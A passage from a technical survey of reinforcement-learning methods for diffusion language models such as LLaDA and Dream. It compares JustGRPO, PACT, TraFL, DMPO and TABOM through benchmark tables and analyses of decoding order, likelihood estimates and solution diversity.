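
| Benchmark | Attempts | Left to right | EGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 74.8 | 80.4 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 83.0 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
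| HumanEval | 8 | 34.5 | 38.5 |
| HumanEval | 16 | 41.8 | 49.1 |
| HumanEval | 64 | 54.5 | 69.7 |

On HumanEval, the advantage grew from 4.0 points with 8 attempts to 15.2 with 64, close to left-to-right decoding's lead over the usual decoder in the original study. The 64-attempt figure is the noisiest because each problem had only 64 answers, so one lucky success was enough to count the problem as solved.

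Filling in a token early at an uncertain position seems to change how the rest of the answer develops. On average, the decoding orders of two attempts at the same HumanEval problem differed by 0.39 with top-probability selection and by 0.52 with EGI, where 0 means identical orders.

The higher temperature at the first step could also have produced the gain. To check, Jeon and colleagues raised the first-step temperature of left-to-right decoding to 0.9 as well, and pass@k hardly changed. However, that decoder always starts right after the question, where the model may assign most of the probability to one word. Raising the first-step temperature of top-probability selection would better test whether the choice of position matters.

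### Rollouts from the usual decoder

Olausson and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues both reproduced the original finding that low-confidence remasking covers fewer problems than left-to-right decoding. Both tested LLaDA, and Olausson and colleagues also tested Dream. The original explanation is less well supported, because most of the loss on LLaDA comes from how the decoder filters tokens. A decoder without that filter can match or beat left-to-right order while still choosing its own positions. However, the evidence against the original explanation covers only two versions of LLaDA and at most 64 attempts. None of these studies repeated the 1,024-attempt comparison with top-probability selection, so free-order decoding may still be unable to solve some of the 35 HumanEval problems.

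The filter affects much of the training described so far. Jeon and colleagues report that d1, wd1, SPG and AGRPO all use low-confidence remasking. They also found it in the public code for TraceRL's rollouts on Dream and for a version of d2, although both papers describe choosing the position first. The public code may differ from the code that produced the published results. Where the filter is active, raising the temperature adds less variety to the rollouts than one would expect from its value. Groups are then more likely to have identical rewards, which makes them useless to GRPO.

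Trajectory-based methods have a further problem with this decoder, because their formula for the probability of a step is correct only if the decoder chooses positions before it samples. In the two-position example, the update would give "so" a probability of 70% at the first position, although the decoder always writes "so" when remasking picks that position. The update then uses the right partly masked texts but the wrong probabilities, so it is not the exact gradient for the decoder that produced those texts. Top-probability selection at a temperature of 1 avoids this error.

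More varied rollouts do not necessarily produce a better model. Olausson and colleagues trained LLaDA with d1's update for 72 hours on four A100 GPUs, using rollouts from three decoders. The first worked from left to right, the second committed every token with a confidence above 0.6, and the third softened that threshold, giving a token a 50% chance of being committed at a confidence of 0.6 and a 12% chance at 0.4. Before training, the soft threshold had a slightly lower pass@k than left-to-right decoding, but it solved 70% of MATH-500 problems with about 4,000 forward passes per problem, while left-to-right decoding needed about 8,000.

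On GSM8K, the soft threshold completed about 44,000 training steps in the 72 hours and left-to-right decoding about 21,000. Both threshold decoders led to better final accuracy than left-to-right rollouts. Before training, the soft threshold had a higher pass@k than the hard one and more varied rewards within each group, but it often did no better after training, so pass@k did not predict the result well here. Part of the reason may be d1's crude one-pass estimate, which does not account for how the decoder produced a rollout. Jeon and colleagues did see gains from training on EGI rollouts with other updates. Ni and colleagues' method, JustGRPO, uses left-to-right rollouts because the model can compute their probabilities exactly.

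## Training left to right and decoding in parallel: JustGRPO

JustGRPO generates its rollouts strictly from left to right, one token at a time, and scores them in the same order. The trained model then decodes by confidence within blocks of 32 tokens, or commits several tokens per step. Ni and colleagues obtained some of the highest mathematics scores for LLaDA-8B despite this mismatch, which suggests that training does not have to follow the final decoder's trajectories.

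The mismatch is only partial, because confidence-based decoding fills the leftmost open position in 73% of LLaDA's steps. When it fills a later position first, that token stays visible while the model fills the gap before it. Left-to-right training never includes text with such a gap.

### The probability of the next token

To score token $k$ of an answer, the training program leaves the question and the first $k-1$ tokens visible and masks everything from position $k$ onwards. The network predicts a token for every masked position, but the program reads only the prediction at position $k$:

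$$\pi_\theta(y_k\mid y_{<k},q)=p_\theta\big(y_k\mid q,\;y_1,\dots,y_{k-1},\;\text{all later positions masked}\big)$$

The product of these probabilities over all positions is the exact likelihood of the answer under left-to-right decoding. A left-to-right decoder can reach each answer along only one trajectory, so the sum over trajectories that defines the sequence likelihood has a single term. *Fork-dLLM* (Frković, Jazbec and Naesseth, 2026) describes JustGRPO as using the likelihood of a trajectory. The product can still differ from the answer's likelihood under the decoder used in testing.

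GRPO then works without modification. Ni and colleagues sample 16 rollouts per question at a temperature of 1.0, so the rollouts follow the same probabilities that the objective computes. They make one update per batch, which keeps the ratio at 1, and they use no KL penalty.

The disadvantage is the amount of computation. LLaDA's attention covers the whole text, so revealing one more token changes the computation at every position. An autoregressive model can give the probabilities of all the tokens in a single pass, but LLaDA needs a separate pass for each one. A 256-token answer takes 256 passes to generate and another 256 to score.

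### Accuracy and the comparison with PACT

At a length of 256 tokens, JustGRPO scored 89.1% on GSM8K, 45.1% on MATH-500, 49.4% on HumanEval and 52.4% on MBPP. SPG, the best of the three methods that Ni and colleagues re-ran under the same protocol, scored 86.9% on GSM8K and 41.8% on MATH-500. JustGRPO's leads on these two benchmarks are about 1.7 and 1.1 standard errors of the difference, which is too small to show that left-to-right training is better. Changing the order between training and testing did no visible harm.

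PACT trains on steps much closer to those of its test decoder and ended with almost the same scores:

| | JustGRPO | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Order in rollouts | Left to right | Close to confidence order |
| Weights trained | All | LoRA only |
| Tokens per step in testing | 1 | 2 |
| GSM8K | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| MATH-500 | 45.1 | 44.4 |

These results do not support a ranking. The 0.7-point difference on MATH-500 is far below the sampling error, and PACT's model ran half as many decoding steps per answer. Singh and Belilovsky also chose PACT's checkpoint by test accuracy and did not compare it with JustGRPO. Using LoRA probably matters less. *ForkGRPO* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes 89.6% on GSM8K and 46.0% on MATH-500 for a LoRA version of JustGRPO, from JustGRPO's official code repository.

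An exact likelihood is not enough to produce such scores. Ni and colleagues trained another version that decoded its rollouts in one random order, fixed throughout training. Its likelihoods were just as exact, but it reached only 82.2% on GSM8K, up from 78.6% before training. Random order produces many broken answers that earn no reward, and it also differs more from the test decoder's order than left-to-right order does, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rollout quality from that of similarity to test decoding. PACT lost no accuracy with a nearly random order, but it shuffled positions only within blocks of 32 and drew a new order for each rollout.

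JustGRPO had little effect on general knowledge and everyday reasoning. On four held-out benchmarks, the largest change was a drop from 88.5% to 87.5% on ARC-C, a set of school science questions. MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, went from 65.5% to 65.8%.

### Decoding the trained model in parallel

Ni and colleagues tested parallel decoding with the EB sampler, which needs no training and limits how much uncertainty the decoder can accept in one step. On MBPP, JustGRPO's lead over the untrained model grew from 10.6 points at one token per step to 25.5 points at about five tokens per step. The untrained model's accuracy fell sharply as the steps became larger, while the trained model's fell much less.

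They conclude that left-to-right training improves the model's underlying distribution instead of fitting it to one decoding path. The result does rule out the simplest worry, that the model would work well only in the order it was trained on. The model uses the same weights to predict tokens under every pattern of masks, so what it learns from one pattern can carry over to others.

However, the growing lead could also come from the model becoming more certain of its answers. Suppose a model writes "New York" or "Mexico City" with equal probability and never mixes them when it commits one word at a time. If it commits both words at once, it produces a mixture such as "New City" 50% of the time. If training raises the probability of "New York" to 95%, mixtures fall to 9.5%. Parallel decoding then makes far fewer errors, although the model has only come to favour one of the answers it already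 gave.

TraceRL's models also became more confident and committed more tokens per step after training. Repeated sampling could help separate the two explanations, because a model that has merely become more certain should gain less from extra attempts. Ni and colleagues report only single-answer accuracy for the trained model, so their results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

Frković and colleagues tested the public JustGRPO checkpoint with two parallel decoders. On GSM8K, it matched the best accuracy of their own method, described below, with fewer forward passes. On MATH-500, it scored 37% to 38%, while their model reached about 40%. JustGRPO's score is well below the 45.1% reported in its paper, but differences in the evaluation other than the decoders may have contributed to the drop.

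### JustGRPO-Fast and cheaper rollouts

JustGRPO-Fast computes the probability ratios only at the 25% of positions with the highest entropy. The rollout has already recorded the entropies, so choosing the positions takes almost no extra time. A 256-token answer needs 64 scoring passes instead of 256. On GSM8K, JustGRPO-Fast reached accuracy comparable to full JustGRPO's in less time. Full JustGRPO had taken about as long as ESPO to reach ESPO's best accuracy, and then continued to improve.

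The saving is limited because the rollouts still run one token at a time. If a forward and backward pass together count as three forward passes, full JustGRPO needs the equivalent of 256 + 768 = 1,024 forward passes per answer, and JustGRPO-Fast needs 256 + 192 = 448, more than half of them for generation. Like EGSPO, JustGRPO-Fast leaves out the low-entropy positions without compensating for them, so its gradient is biased.

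Frković and colleagues also reduce the compute needed for rollouts. Their decoder commits every token above a confidence threshold in parallel. When no token reaches the threshold, it commits one token at the leftmost open position, whereas the usual threshold decoder commits the most confident one. They call these single-token steps fallback steps and train the model only on them.

They trained their method and JustGRPO-Fast with LoRA for 12 hours each on four H100 GPUs, restricting JustGRPO-Fast to the top 20% of positions. Their method gained 6.7 points on GSM8K and JustGRPO-Fast gained 2.1. Most of the difference arose because their method completed 3.4 times as many training steps in that time. After 100 steps each, the two scored 83.8% and 83.9%, although JustGRPO-Fast had used 1.9 times as many backward passes. In this experiment, fully left-to-right rollouts gave no advantage per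 training step.

Frković and colleagues also found evidence against strictly matching the training decoder to the test decoder. When they trained with rollouts from the usual threshold decoder, the same kind they used for testing, training collapsed after roughly 220 steps, while the version with the leftmost fallback remained stable. They suspect that the usual fallback creates a feedback loop in which training changes the model's confidence, which then determines the positions to decode next. Another possible cause is that this fallback filters tokens in the same way as low-confidence remasking, so the update uses the wrong probabilities.

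### Finer credit on left-to-right rollouts

Jia and colleagues keep JustGRPO's left-to-right order but branch from three points in the first half of one answer. They prefer points just after a sentence or line break where the model is uncertain about the next token. The model writes eight continuations from each point, and their average reward serves as the value of the partial answer, as in d-TreeRPO.

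A segment between two points gets the change in value $\Delta V$ as its advantage, after a correction that shrinks changes small enough to be noise:

$$A=\Delta V\cdot\frac{(\Delta V)^2}{(\Delta V)^2+u}$$

With eight continuations and rewards of 0 or 1, $u$ is 0.0625 for the segments between branching points. A rise in value from 0.25 to 0.75 gives an advantage of 0.4, while a rise of 0.125, which is one more correct continuation out of eight, gives only 0.025.

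To isolate the effect of this credit, Jia and colleagues started from the public JustGRPO checkpoint and trained it for ten more updates, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. The first of the four versions below used 16 answers per question, and the other three used 32.

| Training | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| JustGRPO | 88.8 |
| Branches, compared only with others from the same point | 89.7 |
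| Branches, segment credit only | 89.5 |
| Branches with both | 90.3 |

Adding segment credit to the same branching scheme raised accuracy by 0.6 points. This is more direct evidence for finer credit than comparisons between complete methods can give, but the gain is small and comes from a short continuation on one benchmark.

### Changing only the rollouts

Jeon and colleagues tested whether rollouts need to run from left to right. They trained LLaDA-8B with SPG, JustGRPO and d2, giving every run the same compute budget and changing only the decoder that produced the rollouts. One decoder worked from left to right, and the other, EGI, started at the most uncertain position and then chose positions by confidence.

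| Objective | Rollouts | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPG | Left to right | 82.1 | 37.8 | 38.4 | 42.8 |
| SPG | EGI | 84.1 | 39.6 | 40.2 | 43.4 |
| JustGRPO | Left to right | 81.1 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 44.0 |
| JustGRPO | EGI | 83.2 | 38.2 | 39.0 | 44.6 |
| d2 | Left to right | 81.7 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 43.6 |
| d2 | EGI | 85.3 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 44.2 |

EGI rollouts did better in all twelve comparisons. Many of the differences are small (only two or three problems on HumanEval), but chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. During JustGRPO training on GSM8K, EGI rollouts also earned higher average rewards and varied more within each group, which gives GRPO more to learn from.

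### Why JustGRPO scored 81% instead of 89%

With left-to-right rollouts, JustGRPO scored eight points lower on GSM8K here than in its own paper. The two groups used very different settings:

| Setting | Ni and colleagues | Jeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | All | LoRA, with the base model in 4-bit precision |
| Rollouts per question | 16 | 8 |
| Rollout temperature | 1.0 | 0.6 |
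| Updates per batch | 1 | 4 |
| Strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$ | 0 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ |

The official LoRA version reached 89.6%, so LoRA alone cannot explain the gap. The compute budget is a more likely cause, because it includes the passes JustGRPO uses to compute exact likelihoods. Generating an answer takes 256 passes with any of the three methods. Jeon and colleagues count the four updates as adding the equivalent of 16 passes per answer for SPG and 2,048 for JustGRPO. JustGRPO therefore trained on less than an eighth as many answers as SPG. JustGRPO-Fast gained little in 12 hours, which also suggests that the method needs a large budget. No experiment has changed these settings one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

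The low scores limit what the experiment can show about JustGRPO at full performance. EGI might help most in short training runs, and its advantage could shrink or disappear in a run that reaches 89%.

### Order in the rollouts and in the objective

With EGI rollouts, JustGRPO's objective still scores the answer from left to right, although the decoder generated it in another order. The likelihood is therefore no longer exact for that decoder, and Jeon and colleagues call this version a surrogate. It still outperformed the version whose rollouts and objective used the same order, so in this setting the benefit of better rollouts was greater than the harm from the mismatch.

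d2 offers a way to check whether the objective should follow the rollout's order, because its updates use texts from the recorded trajectory. On GSM8K, switching to EGI helped d2 by 3.6 points and the other two methods by about 2. On the other three benchmarks, d2 gained no more than SPG did. Following the rollout's order may have helped on GSM8K, but there is no consistent benefit.

The experiment also leaves two possible explanations for EGI's advantage. Its rollouts are more varied than left-to-right rollouts, and they are closer to the test decoder, which fills confident positions first in blocks of the same size. Training with ordinary top-probability rollouts, without the uncertain first step, would help to separate the two explanations. If those rollouts did as well as EGI's, the gain would probably come from matching the test decoder's order.

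## When reward training concentrates on few solutions: TraFL

JustGRPO may have made LLaDA more certain of answers it already gave, and repeated sampling is one way to check. In May 2026, Ahmadi and colleagues published such a test of the public ESPO and JustGRPO checkpoints. They argue that rewarding only the finished answer makes a diffusion model settle on a few decoding trajectories and lose correct solutions it could reach before. They call this trajectory locking and designed TraFL (Trajectory Flow Balancing) to avoid it. TraFL did better than ESPO and JustGRPO under repeated sampling, but the experiments do not show that locking is the reason.

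### How a few trajectories could take over

The argument starts from the expected reward for a question:

$$J=\sum_y r(y)\,p_\theta(y\mid q)$$

The objective $J$ depends on the sequence likelihood of each answer, but not on how that likelihood is divided among the trajectories that lead to it. For example, if a model reaches a correct answer along two trajectories with a probability of 20% each, changing these to 39% and 1% leaves $J$ the same, so the objective gives the model no incentive to keep using both.

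Training samples some trajectories and directly reinforces only those. If one of two equally successful trajectories happens to be sampled more often early on, it receives more updates, becomes more probable and is then sampled even more often. Ahmadi and colleagues present this as a mechanism that can reduce coverage in practice, and they say it is not a theorem.

The paper's mathematical model gives each trajectory a score, and the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities changes only if their scores differ. Two trajectories that end in the same answer earn the same reward, so under a pure final reward the model predicts no locking between them. Locking would require their scores to differ for some other reason, such as uneven sampling or credit assignment.

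Ordinary gradient ascent gives the argument better support. Suppose a model has three possible trajectories with a separate adjustable logit for each. Two are correct, with probabilities of 20% and 10%, and the third is wrong. The gradient raises the logit of each correct trajectory in proportion to its current probability, so the more common one pulls ahead even without any luck in sampling:

| Success rate | First correct trajectory | Second correct trajectory | Ratio |
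|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 77% | 60% | 17% | 3.5 |
| 93% | 80% | 13% | 6.0 |

A real network uses the same weights for all trajectories, so reinforcing one also changes the others. The strength of the effect in LLaDA therefore has to be measured experimentally.

The same calculation applies if the two trajectories end in different correct answers, so a model can concentrate on one solution even if it has only one path to each. Autoregressive models have exactly one path per answer, and Zhou found that GRPO made them lose rare solutions too.

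### Trajectory variety and answer variety

The last step of the argument is that a model cannot produce more distinct answers than it has trajectories, because each trajectory ends in one answer. The same holds for entropy: the entropy of the answers is at most the entropy of the trajectories. This is true, but it is only an upper limit. Take two correct answers, A and B, with three trajectories each:

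| Trajectories in use | Trajectory entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All six, equally likely | 1.79 | 0.69 |
| One to A and one to B | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Three to A, none to B | 1.10 | 0 |

If training leaves one trajectory to each answer, trajectory variety falls sharply but both answers survive. If it instead leaves three trajectories, all to answer A, more trajectory variety remains but the other answer is lost. Trajectory variety limits answer variety only when very few trajectories remain, and even a ten-token answer can be decoded in millions of orders.

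Ahmadi and colleagues did not measure how a model spreads its probability over the trajectories to one answer, before and after training. They therefore did not test whether this spread shrinks on the problems where coverage falls, or whether preserving it restores the coverage. An experiment would have to show both to support the argument.

The two methods compared with TraFL are also imperfect examples of locking. JustGRPO's rollouts run strictly from left to right, so each answer has only one trajectory in training. ESPO discards the trajectory and masks the finished answer at random. Neither method favours one sampled path over another to the same answer, although both can still favour some answers over others. The mechanism better fits methods that train on recorded decoding steps, such as CJ-GRPO.

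### The balance loss

TraFL trains towards a reward-tilted target like PACT's, but it applies one condition to the whole trajectory instead of one to each step. The condition comes from Generative Flow Networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to their reward. TraFL minimizes the square of

$$\delta=\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau\mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid q)}-\beta\,r(y)+\log Z(q)$$

where $Z(q)$ makes the target probabilities sum to 1. A larger $\beta$ strengthens the reward here, whereas in PACT it weakens it.

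Suppose the reference model solves a problem 25% of the time, the reward is 0 or 1, and $\beta=2$. Then $Z$ is 2.60. A correct trajectory should become $e^2/2.60$, or about 2.8, times as probable as under the reference model, and a wrong one 0.39 times as probable. The success rate under the target is 71%. Once a trajectory reaches its target probability, making it more probable increases the loss. Trajectories with equal rewards should keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, which is how the loss is meant to prevent trajectories favoured early in training from dominating.

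The value of $Z(q)$ is unknown, so a two-layer network learns to predict $\log Z(q)$ from the model's internal representation of the question. This network trains together with the policy, but its gradient does not change that representation.

Computing the trajectory's probability would take one forward pass per decoding step, so TraFL replaces it with the ELBO of the finished answer divided by the answer's length, the same quantity that ESPO uses in its ratio. TraFL uses four pairs of complementary masks per answer and the same masks for the policy and the reference model, so that some of the sampling noise cancels.

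This substitution removes the trajectory from the loss. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the practical version compares finished answers and does not control how probability is divided among the paths to one answer. TraFL can still keep the model from favouring one correct answer too strongly, but it cannot directly prevent trajectory locking.

Dividing by length also makes the effect of $\beta$ depend on the answer's length. With $\beta=0.05$, a correct answer of 200 tokens should gain a factor of $e^{10}$ in probability over a wrong one of the same length. With $\beta=1$, the factor is $e^{200}$, which no model can come close to if both answers started out reasonably probable.

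Like TraFL, ESPO keeps the model near a reference, since the objective that Ou and colleagues published for it includes a KL penalty towards the reference model. Ahmadi and colleagues nevertheless attribute ESPO's lack of extra variety to optimization without a reference. In theory, maximizing reward with a KL penalty also leads to a reward-tilted distribution. TraFL and ESPO differ in how, and how strongly, they keep the model near the reference. JustGRPO has no KL penalty.

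### DMPO and the choice of normalizer

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, had already trained diffusion models towards a reward-tilted target. Their method, DMPO, works by weighted imitation. It samples $N$ answers to a question from a recent copy of the model and gives each one the weight

$$w_i=\frac{N\,e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}},\qquad \ell_i=\frac{r(y_i)}{\alpha}+\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau_i\mid q)}{p_{\text{old}}(\tau_i\mid q)}$$

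where $\alpha$ plays the role of PACT's $\beta$. The program then masks the finished answers at random and applies the usual pretraining loss, multiplied by these weights. The sum over the batch takes the place of $Z(q)$, so DMPO does not need a network to predict it.

Suppose one of four answers is correct, $\alpha=1$, and the model has not yet moved from the reference. The correct answer gets a weight of 1.90 and each wrong one 0.70. Since all the weights are positive, training makes the wrong answers more probable too. Zhu and colleagues warn that in small batches this can make answers that did not appear less probable, including good ones. To prevent this, they subtract a baseline from each weight. With the simplest baseline, 1, the weights become +0.90 and −0.30. In a small-batch test on Sudoku, the model did not improve without a baseline.

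Ahmadi and colleagues argue that concentration can still return because the sum covers only the answers in the current batch. When the model starts to favour a few answers, only those determine the weights, and answers that no longer appear receive no signal. In their analysis, the answer with the highest weight grows exponentially relative to the others. They expect a learned normalizer to counteract this because training updates it at every step, whichever answers appear.

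The analysis leaves out the baseline and treats the weights as fixed. In DMPO, an answer's weight falls as the answer becomes more probable than it was under the reference model. In the example, once the correct answer's probability relative to the wrong ones has grown by a factor of $e$, all four weights are 1, and subtracting the baseline leaves nothing to reinforce.

A learned normalizer can also adapt to a model that has already concentrated on few solutions. Suppose two correct answers each have a reference probability of 10%, and $\beta=2$. The true $Z$ is 2.28, and the target gives each answer a probability of 32%. If the policy now produces only the first answer, the loss is zero when the network predicts a $Z$ of 0.74. Training can therefore reduce the loss by lowering the predicted $Z$ instead of raising the probability of the second answer. This might take longer if the network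 had already learned the right value, but how much longer is unclear.

Comparing two versions of TraFL that differ only in the normalizer would settle the question, but Ahmadi and colleagues did not make that comparison. DMPO had no public checkpoint at the time, so they could only quote its published single-answer scores, such as 82.4% on GSM8K and 38.2% on MATH-500 at 256 tokens.

### Repeated sampling on the familiar benchmarks

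Ahmadi and colleagues used LoRA to train three versions of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, one each on GSM8K, MATH and programming problems. Training used five rollouts per question and a reward of 0 or 1. For testing, they sampled 16 answers per problem with a parallel decoder in blocks of 32, and decoded ESPO and JustGRPO the same way.

TraFL's average score on GSM8K, MATH-500, HumanEval and MBPP was higher than the untrained model's for every number of attempts $k$ from 1 to 16, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.9, its lead grew with $k$. At 0.6, the untrained model's best temperature, TraFL also led ESPO and JustGRPO at every $k$. TraFL was already ahead with one attempt, so part of its lead at larger $k$ comes from succeeding more often per attempt rather than from covering more kinds of solution.

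The most detailed results are for pass@5 at a temperature of 0.6. TraFL improved on the untrained model in all eight combinations of benchmark and answer length, by 2.0 points on average. These five account for most of the gain:

| Benchmark and length | LLaDA | TraFL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 256 tokens | 50.2 | 54.6 |
| HumanEval, 256 tokens | 53.2 | 54.8 |
| HumanEval, 512 tokens | 53.7 | 55.7 |
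| MBPP, 256 tokens | 59.1 | 62.1 |
| MBPP, 512 tokens | 59.2 | 62.0 |

The gains on HumanEval amount to about three more solved problems. The eight results also come from only three trained models, so they are not fully independent.

ESPO was the better of the two earlier methods, but its pass@5 fell below the untrained model's on GSM8K at 512 tokens and on HumanEval at 256. JustGRPO's pass@5 rose substantially on MBPP but fell on GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH-500 at 512 tokens. JustGRPO's own paper reports large gains in single-answer accuracy on all four benchmarks, so these losses would be consistent with training that mostly made the model more certain. The change of decoder could also explain them, since the single-answer results used one token per step.

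JustGRPO also finished its answers in far fewer decoding steps than the other models. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest this could be a sign of premature locking. But a parallel decoder takes fewer steps whenever a model is more confident or writes shorter answers, so the step count alone does not measure how many different trajectories the model uses.

### Minerva Math and LiveCodeBench

The same models then faced two held-out tasks. The first was the algebra part of Minerva Math, with 1,187 problems. These are the pass@5 scores, with a range where the GSM8K and MATH models differ:

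| Length | ESPO | TraFL |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 71.2–71.4 | 69.5–70.7 |
| 512 tokens | Below TraFL | 75.8–76.3 |

TraFL scored above the untrained model at both lengths and well above JustGRPO. It is doubtful how far this counts as transfer, because the questions, though new to the models, probably belong to the same collection as one model's training data. The algebra part of the MATH test set also has 1,187 problems, and evaluation software often uses the name Minerva Math for problems from MATH.

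On LiveCodeBench, TraFL raised pass@5 from 53.8% to 62.6% at 256 tokens and from 61.4% to 66.3% at 512. ESPO and JustGRPO scored below the untrained model at both lengths. At 256 tokens, TraFL gained most on the hard problems, where it scored 13.6 points above the untrained model and 27.6 above JustGRPO.

These scores are surprisingly high for LLaDA. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model scored 6.1% with one attempt, counting only programs that passed every test. The autoregressive Qwen3-8B scored 24.9% in the same study. Five attempts can raise a success rate at most fivefold, so LLaDA's pass@5 on those problems could not exceed about 31%.

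Li and colleagues used problems released between October 2024 and April 2025, while Ahmadi and colleagues used all 880 in the benchmark's fifth release. Easier problems could explain part of the difference in scores, but TraFL's lead over JustGRPO means it scored at least 27.6% on the hard problems alone. Another possible explanation is a looser scoring rule, such as one that accepts programs passing only some of the tests. Ahmadi and colleagues say they ran each program against the provided test suite, but they don't say how many tests it had to pass. Until that is clear, the ranking of the four models is more informative than the size of the gains.

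### Different training data

The programming results compare models trained on different problems. TraFL trained on 14,632 examples, 11,937 from the AceCode collection and 2,695 from KodCode, while the ESPO and JustGRPO checkpoints trained on 21,000 hard AceCode problems. Ahmadi and colleagues consider the comparison conservative because TraFL had fewer examples.

Fewer examples are not necessarily a disadvantage, though. The AceCode part includes only problems that another model solved some of the time, which are more likely to produce a mixture of correct and wrong rollouts. Data can also affect diversity directly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 versions of the autoregressive model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and finds that the same training method leads to different levels of diversity depending on the data used before it. ESPO also trained all the weights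 of its programming model, while TraFL used LoRA. The mathematics comparison is cleaner because all three methods used the same two training sets.

### Counting distinct solutions

A higher pass@k does not show whether a model solves problems in more ways, so Ahmadi and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.4 two sets of answers to the same problem and asked which contained more distinct approaches. Differences in wording, variable names or final answers did not count as distinct approaches. The main comparison used only the correct answers from each set of 16, and only problems that both models had solved at least once.

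| Benchmark | Comparison | First more varied | Second more varied | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | TraFL and LLaDA | 12.4% | 5.1% | 82.5% |
| MATH-500 | ESPO and LLaDA | 7.5% | 10.0% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | TraFL and ESPO | 14.3% | 5.6% | 80.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | TraFL and LLaDA | 31.2% | 19.3% | 49.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | ESPO and LLaDA | 31.1% | 34.0% | 34.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | TraFL and ESPO | 38.3% | 26.4% | 35.3% |

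TraFL's lead was statistically significant in all four of its comparisons, but more than four in five MATH-500 problems were ties. The percentages and the reported p-value of 0.006 are consistent with TraFL winning about 29 problems and the untrained model winning 12.

The number of correct solutions in each set could explain some of this lead. Suppose two models each use a common method in 90% of their correct solutions and a rare one in 10%. A set of 4 correct solutions includes the rare method 34% of the time, and a set of 12 includes it 72% of the time. TraFL solves problems more often than the untrained model, so its sets probably contain more correct solutions on average. Ahmadi and colleagues do not mention matching the sizes of the sets. Drawing the same number of correct solutions from each model would remove this advantage.

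The ESPO results only partly support the idea that reward training narrows a model's solutions. Among correct answers, the judge found small differences in variety between ESPO and the untrained model. When wrong answers were included, it found the untrained model more varied on 44.2% of LiveCodeBench problems and ESPO more varied on 14.5%.

### PACT's re-run of TraFL

Singh and Belilovsky trained TraFL on GSM8K with PACT's rollout settings and the same 900 batches. According to them, the TraFL paper gives no value for $\beta$, so they tried three. LLaDA started at 79.2% with 256-token answers, and PACT had reached 89.1%. The best checkpoint of each TraFL run compares with the starting point as follows:

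| Value of $\beta$ | Best accuracy (%) | Change from the start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81.5 | +2.3 |
| 1 | 83.4 | +4.2 |
| 10 | 72.0 | −7.2 |

With $\beta=0.05$, the target difference between correct and wrong answers was smaller than the noise in the likelihood estimate, and accuracy soon returned to the starting level. With $\beta=1$, accuracy peaked at step 300 and then declined. Over the last third of training, the $\beta=1$ run was 12.8 points behind PACT and the $\beta=0.05$ run was 8.6 points behind. Since the $\beta=0.05$ run was back at its starting level, the $\beta=1$ run was about 4 points below the untrained model. With $\beta=10$, the reward collapsed.

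Singh and Belilovsky attribute the decline to using a single condition for all 128 decoding steps, which lets errors at different steps cancel. If one step's log-probability is 2 too high and another's is 2 too low, the total has no error, while PACT's separate conditions give a squared error of 8. But TraFL also differs from PACT in its likelihood estimate and its normalizer, so the experiment does not isolate this cause.

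The comparison uses their own implementation of TraFL, with eight rollouts per question instead of five and a reward that includes a format term. The three values of $\beta$ are also far apart, and a value between 0.05 and 1 might have worked better.

The scores are for one greedy answer per problem, so the re-run casts doubt on TraFL's stability and single-answer accuracy but does not compare the two methods' coverage.

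## Evidence from supervised training and larger models: TABOM and DiffusionGemma

Most of the methods so far change both the texts a model trains on and how reward enters the update, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributes. TABOM helps separate the two because it trains on a model's own decoding trajectories without reinforcement learning. Nearly all the experiments so far also use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, but DiffusionGemma applies reinforcement learning to a model with 25.2 billion. TABOM and DiffusionGemma also provide evidence on held-out tasks, where results for 8-billion-parameter models are mixed. TraFL improved results on LiveCodeBench, while ESPO and JustGRPO worsened them.

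### Fine-tuning on the model's own answers

In *Self-Distilled Trajectory-Aware Boltzmann Modeling*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B answer about 12,000 mathematics and 17,000 programming questions and recorded the order in which the decoder committed the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA, separately for mathematics and programming. The results below are for Dream after training on programming, so the last three benchmarks are held-out tasks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

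| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 58.0 | 81.4 | 39.8 | 56.6 |
| Reference answers, random masks | 61.6 | 58.0 | 52.3 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| Own answers, random masks | 53.7 | 59.2 | 81.8 | 41.6 | 57.1 |
| TABOM | 60.4 | 60.6 | 81.7 | 42.4 | 55.5 |

Standard fine-tuning on the dataset's reference answers raised the HumanEval score by 8.9 points but lowered the GSM8K score by 29.1, a severe case of forgetting. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers avoided the forgetting but taught the model little, raising its HumanEval score by one point, or fewer than two problems.

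TABOM also avoided most of the forgetting, but so did training with random masks on the same answers. The benefit therefore comes from using the model's own answers rather than from the decoding order. The model already gives these answers a fairly high probability, so training on them changes it less. Reinforcement learning has the same advantage because it trains on the model's rollouts, which may be why JustGRPO hardly affected LLaDA's general knowledge.

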